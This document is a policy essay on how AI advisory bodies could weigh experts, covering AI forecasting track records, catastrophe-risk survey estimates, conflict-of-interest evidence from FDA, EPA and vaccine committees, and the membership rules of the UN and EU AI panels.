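| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were already higher than most people's. According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Developments that company heads expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

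People who expected very fast progress overestimated its pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the quantitative forecasts in their own *AI 2027* scenario and found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. They revised that estimate to about 75% in July. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. On any of these estimates, these very worried forecasters predicted capabilities more accurately than the superforecasters did.

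This record is informal. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, chose the questions and scored the answers, and Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own forecasts. The errors also share a cause, because AI progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters had to guess whether the faster trend would last. Todd forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, and also misread test scores by overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards, so an old score can penalise someone for an error they no longer make.

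Forecasters did much better at predicting AI's effects on the world. Most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, including those who underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. These economic forecasts are the closest thing in Todd's review to a track record on AI's consequences. A body that used capability forecasts to decide whom to trust on harm would be assuming a link that the past 18 months don't support.

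It would also give a great deal of weight to the heads of AI companies, the first people that most conflict-of-interest rules would remove.

### From capabilities to harm

Capability forecasts still matter for AI risk because people expect more danger if AI improves quickly. The best data on these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that repeatedly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error in how the institute had presented a question about what people would later judge to have happened, and the institute corrected its report.

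The ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow case AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the experts:

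| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If $q$ is the chance of rapid progress, and we ignore the speeds in between, an expert's overall estimate for 2100 should be

$$P = q \times 10\% + (1-q) \times 2\%$$

Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance gets a risk estimate of 2.8%, and someone who gives it a 50% chance gets 6%. A forecaster with a record of underestimating AI has probably set $q$ too low, so their risk estimate should go up. This is the legitimate use of a capability record, but its effect is limited. Moving $q$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the estimate by five, while the estimates of the AI specialists and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of eight. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different people about different outcomes, but it suggests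 that much of the gap comes from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do, which the formula represents with the 2% and the 10%. Test scores can't be used to tell who is right about those numbers.

In the same wave, superforecasters gave a higher median chance than experts did of a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050. The 2022 tournament suggests that the two groups differ instead on whether a disaster could grow until it threatened everyone. Panelists disagreed about this in their written reasons, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

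### AI systems as forecasters

A rule that weighted forecasters only by their performance would treat humans and AI systems alike, and AI systems now have forecasting records too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, names systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind that are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. ForecastBench is the institute's own ongoing test, and its questions have no known answers when the systems make their forecasts.

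According to Harford, the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best specialised AI system 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special tuning score just over 61. Harford's explanation of the index matches the formula

$$\text{index} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{B}\right)$$

where $B$ is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Answering 50% to everything scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. On this scale the best human and machine forecasters are both a long way from perfect.

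Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake, but its objections are specific. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows teams forecast better than individuals. The institute itself says its adjustment for the difference in questions becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also notes that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it could see. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested the benchmark's entrants against the market prices they received. By August 2026, 442 had done worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it.

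Live contests avoid the problem of old human scores. In the summer 2026 round at Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) lists earlier gaps of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so selecting bots by their record made a big difference. In the separate Metaculus Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), whose author works with one of the companies that make them.

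On ordinary short-range questions, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, so a rule based only on forecasting records would give them about the same weight. One reason not to follow that rule for AI risk is that both have underestimated AI progress, as Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In summer 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September.

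Alexander also reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on *conditional* questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Specialists he spoke to think the systems have improved but still trail superforecasters. Governments mostly need conditional answers, such as how much the risk would fall if they limited the training of powerful models. To test this skill, the Forecasting Research Institute has AI systems forecast games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can replay a game from a saved position with one thing changed and see what difference the change made, which nobody can do with real history.

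### Why harm is harder to score

Few people have a useful record of forecasting serious harm, because most of the serious harms that forecasters consider don't happen, and each non-event is only weak evidence about who forecasts better. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 5% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. Each disaster that doesn't occur favors the second forecaster by a factor of only $0.99/0.95$, or about 1.04, so it would take 73 non-events in a row to favor that forecaster by 20 to 1. A single disaster would favor the first forecaster by 5 to 1.

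Good calibration in general is only weak evidence that an estimate of AI risk can be trusted. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million resolved questions on four platforms, crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Extinction forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened.

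One substitute for a forecasting record is intersubjective accuracy, or how well someone predicts other participants' views, which the institute measured in its tournament. The participants who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, so a government that weighted people by this skill would get a lower estimate of AI risk. But someone can predict colleagues' opinions well without judging AI risk well. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so the measure favors anyone whose views are typical of the group. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a 2022 proposal for a new generation of tournaments, accepts that debates about the distant future stall because there is no reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

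Another substitute is to find near-term events that would change people's minds. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The worried side, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical side, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both sides searched for *cruxes*, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would shift their estimates most.

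An invented example shows how a crux can narrow the gap between two sides' risk estimates. Suppose the worried side gives some warning sign a 40% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, they will raise their estimate from 20% to 25%, and if it doesn't, they will lower it to 16.7%. They expect their estimate to stay at 20% on average, since 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 16.7 is 20. Sceptics who give the sign only a 10% chance expect the worried side to end up at 17.5% on average, so each side expects the outcome to surprise the other more than itself.

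In the study, one of the near-term events judged most likely to bring the two sides' estimates closer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Neither side moved much towards the other during the project. If the people who disagree most can't name a near-term event that would bring their estimates together, a government shouldn't expect records of near-term forecasts to do so.

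### What 2030 could settle

Several questions will nevertheless resolve soon enough to test more than capability forecasting:

| Question | Forecasts | What a good forecast would show |
|---|---|---|
| Will the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirm by 2030 that human-level AI exists? | Experts 9%, superforecasters 1% | Skill on capabilities |
| How much cybercrime loss will be reported to the FBI in 2028? | Experts: $35 billion if AI progress is slow, $50 billion if rapid | Skill on harm |
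| Will an AI-driven event cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031? | Both groups: roughly one in six | Skill on harm |
| Will the US, UK or EU restrict an AI system's first release on safety grounds by 2030? | Both groups: 50% | Skill on government responses |
| Will AI kill a tenth of humanity by 2030? | Experts: 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid | Almost nothing, if the answer is no |

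The cybercrime question seems the most useful. It produces a new figure for reported losses every year, starting from nearly $21 billion in 2025, so scorers can measure how far off each forecast was. Because forecasters give separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress, scorers can also judge forecasts of damage separately from forecasts of progress, which other questions mix together. If progress turns out to be rapid, they can ignore the slow-progress answers and see who was right about how much damage it does. Reported losses are an imperfect measure, since many victims don't go to the FBI.

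Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to the question about a large AI-driven event, so it can't separate them from each other, but it can separate both groups from the general public, whose median was much lower. The result of the question about restrictions can depend heavily on its wording. The US directive that led Anthropic to disable two models came days after the ninth wave closed, but it didn't count because the company had already released them.

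In 2030 the Forecasting Research Institute will also score the tournament's next batch of questions. It can then check whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction from those who forecast well over two. By then the participants' risk estimates will be eight years old, and some participants will have changed their minds. The expert panel can track such changes. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth wave, which was the first to repeat a question from the opening wave in summer 2025. The repeated question asked how much AI will affect human society by 2040.

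## Does excluding people with a stake make the judgment better?

If forecasting records can't show whose estimate of AI risk to trust, a government might still improve its panel by removing people who have a reason to slant their answers. The climate, cancer and medicines bodies all do this in some form, largely to protect their standing with outsiders. This may or may not make their answers more accurate. The best data on this come from medicine, where companies pay for much of the research and expert committees vote on the companies' products.

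### Sponsored studies and their conclusions

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review pools 75 papers, each comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. In its results, a ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in sponsored studies.

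| Outcome | Ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Results on harm favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. On the standard checks for bias, the sponsored studies did better on blinding (hiding from patients and doctors who gets the real treatment) and no worse on how they assigned patients to treatments or reported outcomes. Cochrane concludes that these checks can't detect whatever produces the gap.

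Some of the gap may not come from bias, since a company has good reason to pay for trials of drugs it expects to work. But that doesn't explain the third row, which shows that sponsored studies were more likely to reach conclusions their own results didn't support. Readers can correct for this by looking at the results and ignoring the conclusions. An AI panel could do the same with a developer's safety report if the developer published its full test results.

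These are biases in studies. To see what happens when a panel removes people, we need votes.

### Recounting the votes of drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside scientists to vote on whether to approve drugs. Lurie and colleagues reviewed the transcripts of all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 for *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006). At the time, Peter Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over the secrecy of its advisers' finances.

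At 73% of the meetings, at least one voter declared a financial tie, usually consulting work or an investment. Only 1% of the committee members' appearances ended in recusal. Lurie and colleagues took the 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug and recounted the votes without members who had ties to the drug's maker or to a competitor. The recount was less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and unchanged at four. The rest had no such members. The margin typically moved by about three votes, but the result never changed.

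The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that the agency's supporters took this as proof that its conflict rules were working. It also reported that none of the results at 221 meetings would have changed, which overstates the test because most of those meetings had no vote to recount. The finding is also weak evidence that the rules worked, because they had removed hardly anyone.

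The individual votes show a small tendency in the companies' favour. Members with any tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members of the same committee without one (95% interval 1.03 to 1.17). Lurie and colleagues describe this as a 10% greater likelihood, for each person with a tie, that the meeting as a whole would favour the drug, but their own recount contradicts this. If four members of a 13-person committee have ties, and tied members vote yes 66% of the time while the others do so 60% of the time, the ties add about a quarter of a vote on average.

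Occasionally the effect is much larger. In 2005 a committee considered three COX-2 painkillers, a class of drugs that had been linked to heart problems. Members who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Ten voters had industry ties, so the 37-point gap amounted to nearly four votes on each drug, enough to decide a close vote but not a lopsided one. The meeting fell outside the period of the main study, and newspapers had picked it out because it was so striking, so it shows that an effect this large is possible but not how often it occurs.

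### Ties to one company and ties to several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) from members who also had ties to its competitors. The last column converts the odds ratios into votes, assuming that a member with no ties votes for the sponsor 60% of the time.

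| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Sits on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

A rule that treats every tie alike would miss most of this. Removing someone who sits on one company's advisory board could improve the vote a lot, while removing someone who consults for five drug companies would improve it little. Pham-Kanter therefore wants policymakers to distinguish between kinds of ties. But the evidence for the difference is weaker than it looks in the table. The two odds ratios, 1.49 and 1.16, are fairly close, and one being significant while the other isn't doesn't prove that they differ.

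One result in the earlier study also points the other way. Lurie and colleagues found that members with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug, against their apparent interest, while ties to the sponsor had no clear effect. Only 11 meetings were usable for sponsor ties, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect there. The competitor result fits another explanation Lurie and colleagues suggest, that people who work with drug companies tend to view drug companies favorably in general.

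If ties to rivals cancel out, a consultant to several AI companies would be a fairly safe panellist on a narrow question, such as whether one company's safety tests are adequate. But the companies' interests are not opposed in the same way when the question is the chance of a catastrophe, because a finding that advanced AI is too dangerous to build would hurt all of them. Each additional client would then add to the consultant's stake.

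### Why a gap does not show who is biased

In all these studies, members with ties look biased only in comparison with members without ties. The votes don't show that the members without ties were right, since a committee can be wrong to keep a drug on the market or wrong to withdraw it.

Suppose that staff of AI companies put the chance of some AI disaster at 2% and academics put it at 10%. At least three stories would produce this gap:

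- The staff's pay and shares have pulled their estimates down. Excluding them would help.
- The companies hired people who were already unworried, and worried people turned the jobs down. The staff's views are then as honest as anyone's, and excluding them would remove part of the field's real range of opinion.
- The staff know about safeguards that outsiders haven't seen. Excluding them would make the panel less accurate.

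The academics may also be biased. If the true chance is 2%, as the company staff estimate, only the academics are wrong. If it is 20%, both groups' estimates are too low, and the staff's is further off. A survey that compares the two groups can measure the eight-point gap between them but can't show what the true chance is.

Comparing members tied to one company with members tied to several is a little more informative, because it holds some of this constant. If tied members voted for drugs because they understood them better, members who worked with several companies should have leaned the same way, but they showed no detectable lean. This is evidence against that explanation. It doesn't rule out that companies naturally invite doctors who already like their drugs to join their advisory boards.

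### When exclusion reduces the error

The FDA has long granted waivers that let some committee members with a potential conflict of interest vote. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, one ground for a waiver is that the agency's need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. A simple error formula can be used to calculate this tradeoff.

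Let $s$ be the share of the panel with a stake, $b$ their average lean (how far their estimates sit above or below the truth because of a shared bias), and $t$ the average lean of everyone else. With equal weights, the whole panel's lean is $sb + (1-s)t$. Without the people who have a stake, it is $t$. The panel's mean also has random error, from mistakes that differ from person to person. Call its variance $V_{\text{all}}$ with everyone on the panel and $V_{\text{rest}}$ after the exclusion. The average squared error is the lean squared plus the variance, so exclusion makes the mean more accurate when

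$$\bigl(sb + (1-s)t\bigr)^2 > \bigl(V_{\text{rest}} - V_{\text{all}}\bigr) + t^2$$

The left side is the full panel's bias. The right side contains the knowledge lost through exclusion, which appears as extra random error, and the bias of the people who remain.

Take ten experts estimating what percentage of large companies will suffer a serious AI-enabled break-in in 2030. Four work for AI companies and see misuse reports that nobody else sees, so their typical random error is 8 points, while the other six have a typical random error of 16. If these errors are independent, $V_{\text{all}}$ is $(4 \times 64 + 6 \times 256)/100$, or 17.9, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is $256/6$, or 42.7. The knowledge lost is therefore 24.8. Typical errors of the panel's mean, in percentage points, are then:

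| Company staff's lean | Other experts' lean | Error with everyone | Error without company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 too low | None | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 15 too low | None | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 15 too low | 5 too high | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| 15 too low | 5 too low | 9.9 | 8.2 |

If their colleagues are unbiased, excluding the staff improves the combined judgment only when the staff lean by more than about 12 points. If the colleagues lean the other way, exclusion makes the judgment much worse, because the two leans had been partly cancelling. If they lean the same way, exclusion helps but leaves a large error.

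The number of people with a stake matters in a way that may be surprising. If only one of the ten worked for an AI company, that person would have to lean by about 22 points before exclusion paid, since a single voice moves the mean so little. Strict rules against rare conflicts therefore do little for accuracy, at least when the panel takes a mean. (They may be worth having for other reasons.)

Whether to exclude insiders depends more on what they know than on how many there are. If all ten experts were equally good, with typical errors of 16 and a correlation of 0.5 between any two, removing four insiders would add only 8.5 to the variance, and would reduce the overall error if those insiders leaned by more than about 7 points. Since AI experts read much the same papers, a panel often loses little by excluding some people who know only those papers, but it can lose more by excluding the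 only person who knows a subject. Lurie and colleagues mention an FDA meeting on the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, that had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. But they also found that in seven of the 16 committees, members with conflicts made up no more than 20% of appearances, and they take this as a sign that an agency that tries can find experts without conflicts.

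Letting the staff testify without voting, as some of the bodies described earlier do, can work better than either option in the table. In the table's first row, if the testimony cuts the other six experts' typical error from 16 points to 12, the mean of their estimates has a typical error of 4.9. But the staff may pass on their lean along with their facts. If the testimony pulls the others' estimates more than about 3 points too low, letting the staff vote would have been better.

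To use the formula, an organiser would need numbers for both leans. These are fairly easy to get on questions with known answers. If someone's random error is 8 points, a steady lean of 10 will show clearly over ten test questions, because chance would typically move the average by only 2.5. For an AI catastrophe, nobody can measure either lean. Test questions could also miss a lean, as Cooke's could, because a stake may affect only the answers that nobody can check. The formula still shows which facts an argument about exclusion depends on, and people who argue about exclusion usually discuss only $b$.

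### The environmental agency's own grant holders

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. He reasoned that people who depend on the agency's money can't give it independent advice. The bar didn't apply to grants held by state, local or tribal governments, and scientists who worked for regulated companies could still serve.

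The EPA awards research grants on the subjects its committees advise on, after other scientists have judged the proposals, so a grant is both a financial tie and a sign of knowledge. Excluding grant holders was therefore likely to cause a large loss on the right side of the formula. It was also likely to increase the tilt, because the rule removed people with one kind of stake and kept people with another. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that academics held a much smaller share of the seats on two of the EPA's science committees than before the change of administration. This drop doesn't directly show whether the committees' advice became more or less accurate.

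The courts didn't settle that question either. In 2020 a federal judge in New York and the federal appeals court in Washington both ruled against the ban because the EPA hadn't properly explained why it was abandoning its practice of letting grant holders serve, so a better-explained ban might have survived. The agency then dropped the policy.

A third court, the appeals court in Boston, read the law on advisory committees more broadly when it revived a lawsuit by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, quotes the court's view that an agency must avoid "inappropriate influences by both the appointing authority and any special interest". Conflict-of-interest rules usually address bias among the experts. The court's standard also covers the official who picks them, who can use a conflict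 rule to tilt a committee without mentioning anyone's opinions.

### The vaccine committee

Judge Brian Murphy was ruling on a much bigger exclusion, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s removal of all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) on June 9, 2025. ACIP recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and insurers have to cover those vaccines. Kennedy cited "persistent conflicts of interest" and called the committee little more than a rubber stamp, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'*. The dismissed members replied that ACIP had been among the strictest and most transparent federal committees.

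Kennedy had told the Senate that 97% of the people on the committee had conflicts, but the evidence was old. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) traces the figure to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* traces a related claim, about omissions on members' disclosure forms, to an audit of forms collected in 2007 by all of the CDC's advisory bodies.

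Peter Lurie, whose 2006 study had criticised the FDA's committees, is one of the three researchers who then counted the conflicts. They used the CDC's own database of disclosures and the records of 99 voting meetings:

| | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members reporting any conflict | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| Research support | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Consulting | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
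| Shares, royalties or ownership | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

About 14 members voted at a typical meeting in the last period, so there was less than one reported conflict per meeting, and a consulting or ownership tie about once in ten meetings. Members were also expected to stay out of discussions and votes on any product in which they had a current conflict. The true rate of conflicts was probably lower than the reported rate, because Kanter and colleagues warn that the disclosures include past relationships, and CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers* adds that the count includes research money from the CDC and the National Institutes of Health. However, self-reports can omit conflicts, which would make the reported rate too low.

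So Kennedy's stated reason could justify removing at most one or two people. In the formula, $s$ was about 0.06 even before recusals. A lean of 10 points among the conflicted members would therefore have moved the average by only 0.6 points, but the government lost the knowledge of the whole committee.

Choosing new members had normally taken about two years, with a broad call for candidates and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy named the first replacements two days after the dismissals. By early 2026 the committee had 15 members, and Murphy found that, even on the most generous reading, only six appeared to have "any meaningful experience in vaccines". The other nine included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and a professor of operations management. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but the committee's charter asks for expertise in vaccines or immunisation.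 The government answered that all the members had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds.

Meanwhile, the new committee had voted to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines routinely and, by 8 to 3, to leave the hepatitis B vaccine to parents' individual decisions when a newborn's mother tests negative for the virus. On March 16, 2026, Murphy suspended these votes and 13 of the 15 appointments, finding that the medical groups that had sued were likely to prove the committee unlawfully unbalanced. The law requires a fair balance of viewpoints, and in Murphy's view people without the relevant expertise don't represent any viewpoint in the expert community. On this reading, members must be screened for expertise before the balance of their viewpoints is considered.

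The order was itself a blunt exclusion. Murphy didn't assess the two newest members, who kept their seats, but assumed for the purposes of the motion that they were qualified. Four of the 13 others were people Murphy had counted as having vaccine experience. The government had argued that a suspension should cover only as many appointments as needed to correct the imbalance, according to the *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026). It did not appeal the suspension of the committee's votes. At the appeal hearing on October 6, Chief Judge David Barron said it was hard to know what harm the order was meant to address, according to Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Georgetown Law's docket for *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al* listed no decision by late October.

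By the time of the hearing, the committee had cancelled two meetings and hadn't met since March. The United States had gone from a committee with few conflicts of interest to one with little vaccine expertise, and then to one that gave no advice.

The ACIP case shows what can happen when an official can cite conflicts of interest to replace a whole committee and then choose the replacements. It isn't evidence against ordinary recusal, which ACIP was already using. An AI advisory body could limit this danger by applying its conflict rules to one member at a time, publishing its reasons, and having someone other than the person who ordered the removal choose the replacement.

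Replacing members can also bring in ties that get less scrutiny. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative to speak for the public. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the agency has policed scientists' finances much more closely than these representatives' links to advocacy groups funded by drug companies. In the meetings that Lurie's team studied, at least 32 of the patient groups' statements from the floor came from groups that had taken money from a company with a stake. If an AI panel excludes company staff, their seats might go to charities and think tanks, whose funding deserves the same scrutiny.

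### What the AI evidence can and can't show

The evidence on AI company staff is much thinner. Industry and university researchers had equal medians in the 2023 survey, which makes a very large gap between them unlikely, but a moderate gap is possible. People answer such questions in round numbers, so two groups can have the same median even when their views differ. Suppose a quarter of each group answers exactly 5%, while 35% of the first group and 45% of the second give higher answers. Both medians are 5%, although the second group is more worried.

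"Industry" is also a broad category that includes people who build fraud detectors for banks, whose pay hardly depends on whether governments restrict the most powerful models. Critics worry about the stake held by staff at a few leading companies, and surveys reach few of them. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues had only nine such participants. If individual estimates vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of nine people has a standard error of about 7 points, so it would have to differ from other experts' average by more than roughly 13 points to be distinguishable from chance. Each participant also rated only some of the risks, so probably only one to five company staff contributed to any one figure.

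Nine people hardly affect the average of such a large panel, but a few members can shift the average of a small official panel. If three of ten members worked for leading companies and gave estimates 10 points too low, they would lower the mean by 3 points.

Company money reaches universities as well. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) found that, among computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding could be traced, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Like the disclosure counts in medicine, this shows how common the ties are, not how they affect anyone's judgment. But a rule that excluded everyone with such a tie would remove a large part of the academic field, along with its knowledge.

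People with a stake have been scored on one kind of AI question, the pace of AI progress. In Todd's review, the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated progress, while superforecasters and the public underestimated it by more. The heads' error fits their interests, since fast progress attracts investors. Excluding them from a panel would still have made its forecasts worse, because the remaining members erred further in the other direction. This is close to the third row of the table, with the signs reversed. However, company heads have some control over the progress they are predicting, and they don't have that control over the chance of a catastrophe.

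Safety researchers may also be biased, but towards higher estimates. If a panel replaces company staff with safety researchers, its average will probably rise, since people who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher estimates in the 2023 survey. The organisers can't determine from a survey whether the average rose because the change removed a bias or added one.

Better evidence on this could be gathered for narrower questions. A body could ask staff at two AI companies how likely each company's next model is to fail a given safety test. Suppose both groups say 5% for their own model and 15% for the rival's. That pattern alone wouldn't prove bias, since each group may know of safeguards that the other hasn't seen. But if, over a few dozen tests, the models fail about 5% of the time, the staff were better informed than their rivals, and if the models fail about 15% of the time, the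 staff were biased in their own favour. The organisers could then estimate $b$, at least for questions about a company's own products.

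## What three AI expert bodies do now

Three bodies that advise governments on AI had to decide how to treat company staff before anyone had evidence of that kind, and they chose different rules. The UN's panel admits people who work for AI companies if they disclose it. The EU's panel bars them. The International AI Safety Report lets them comment on drafts written by a separate group.

| | UN panel | EU panel | International AI Safety Report |
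|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the General Assembly votes on them | The European Commission appoints 60 experts | The chair picks the writers and senior advisers; governments nominate an advisory panel |
| Expertise test | "Outstanding expertise" in AI or a related field | A PhD or equivalent experience, plus "proven scientific impact" | The chair's judgment |
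| Quotas | At most two members per nationality or affiliation | One to three members per European country, and at least four-fifths from those countries | None for the writers |
| Conflict rule | Mandatory disclosure, unpublished | No employees or contractors of AI providers; published declarations | Company staff can review drafts |
| Disagreement | Members negotiate a common text | Majority vote for formal alerts | The text describes the range of views |
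| Who controls the text | The members | Members whom the Commission assigns to each task | The chair and the writers |

None of the three bodies weights its members by performance. Neither panel's founding rules provide for test questions or forecasting scores, and the Safety Report has no scoring system. All three instead screen members for expertise, but their methods for settling disagreements give individual members very different amounts of influence.

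### Choosing the UN's forty members

Governments adopted the panel's founding rules by consensus in August 2025, in the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and produce a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The Secretary-General had to choose candidates for their expertise while ensuring a mix of disciplines and a balance of regions and genders, with "due consideration" to governments' nominations. UN employees can't serve.

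More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres credits two UN agencies and the UN's digital technologies office with reviewing the candidates. UN employees could not serve on the panel, but they helped narrow the applicants to 40, which probably shaped the panel's views more than anything the General Assembly did afterwards.

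The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The US government also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported.

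Ukraine's delegate supported having a panel but saw a potential conflict of interest in the Russian nominee, who, he said, had close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists the nominee, Andrei Neznamov, as managing director of human-centred AI at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. That is a smaller job than running the bank, but he still works for a company owned by the state that nominated him. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name without withholding support from the other 39.

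Under the resolution, candidates must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. No interest automatically disqualifies anyone. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl 2026), the UN assessed the declarations before nomination and agreed on safeguards such as recusal where necessary. This goes beyond disclosure, but the declarations are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Neznamov or anyone else has agreed to stay out of particular topics.

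### Company employees on the UN panel

Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel have their main jobs at large US technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce (Oweke, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls wide agreement among governments that the panel needed protection from the influence of big technology companies, but the governments did not bar company staff from membership.

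The quotas do little to limit company influence either. The four company members are from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so none counts towards the limit of two Americans. The limit of two members per affiliation would have allowed each of their companies a second seat. It also doesn't cover looser ties, such as that of Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs a Chinese research laboratory.

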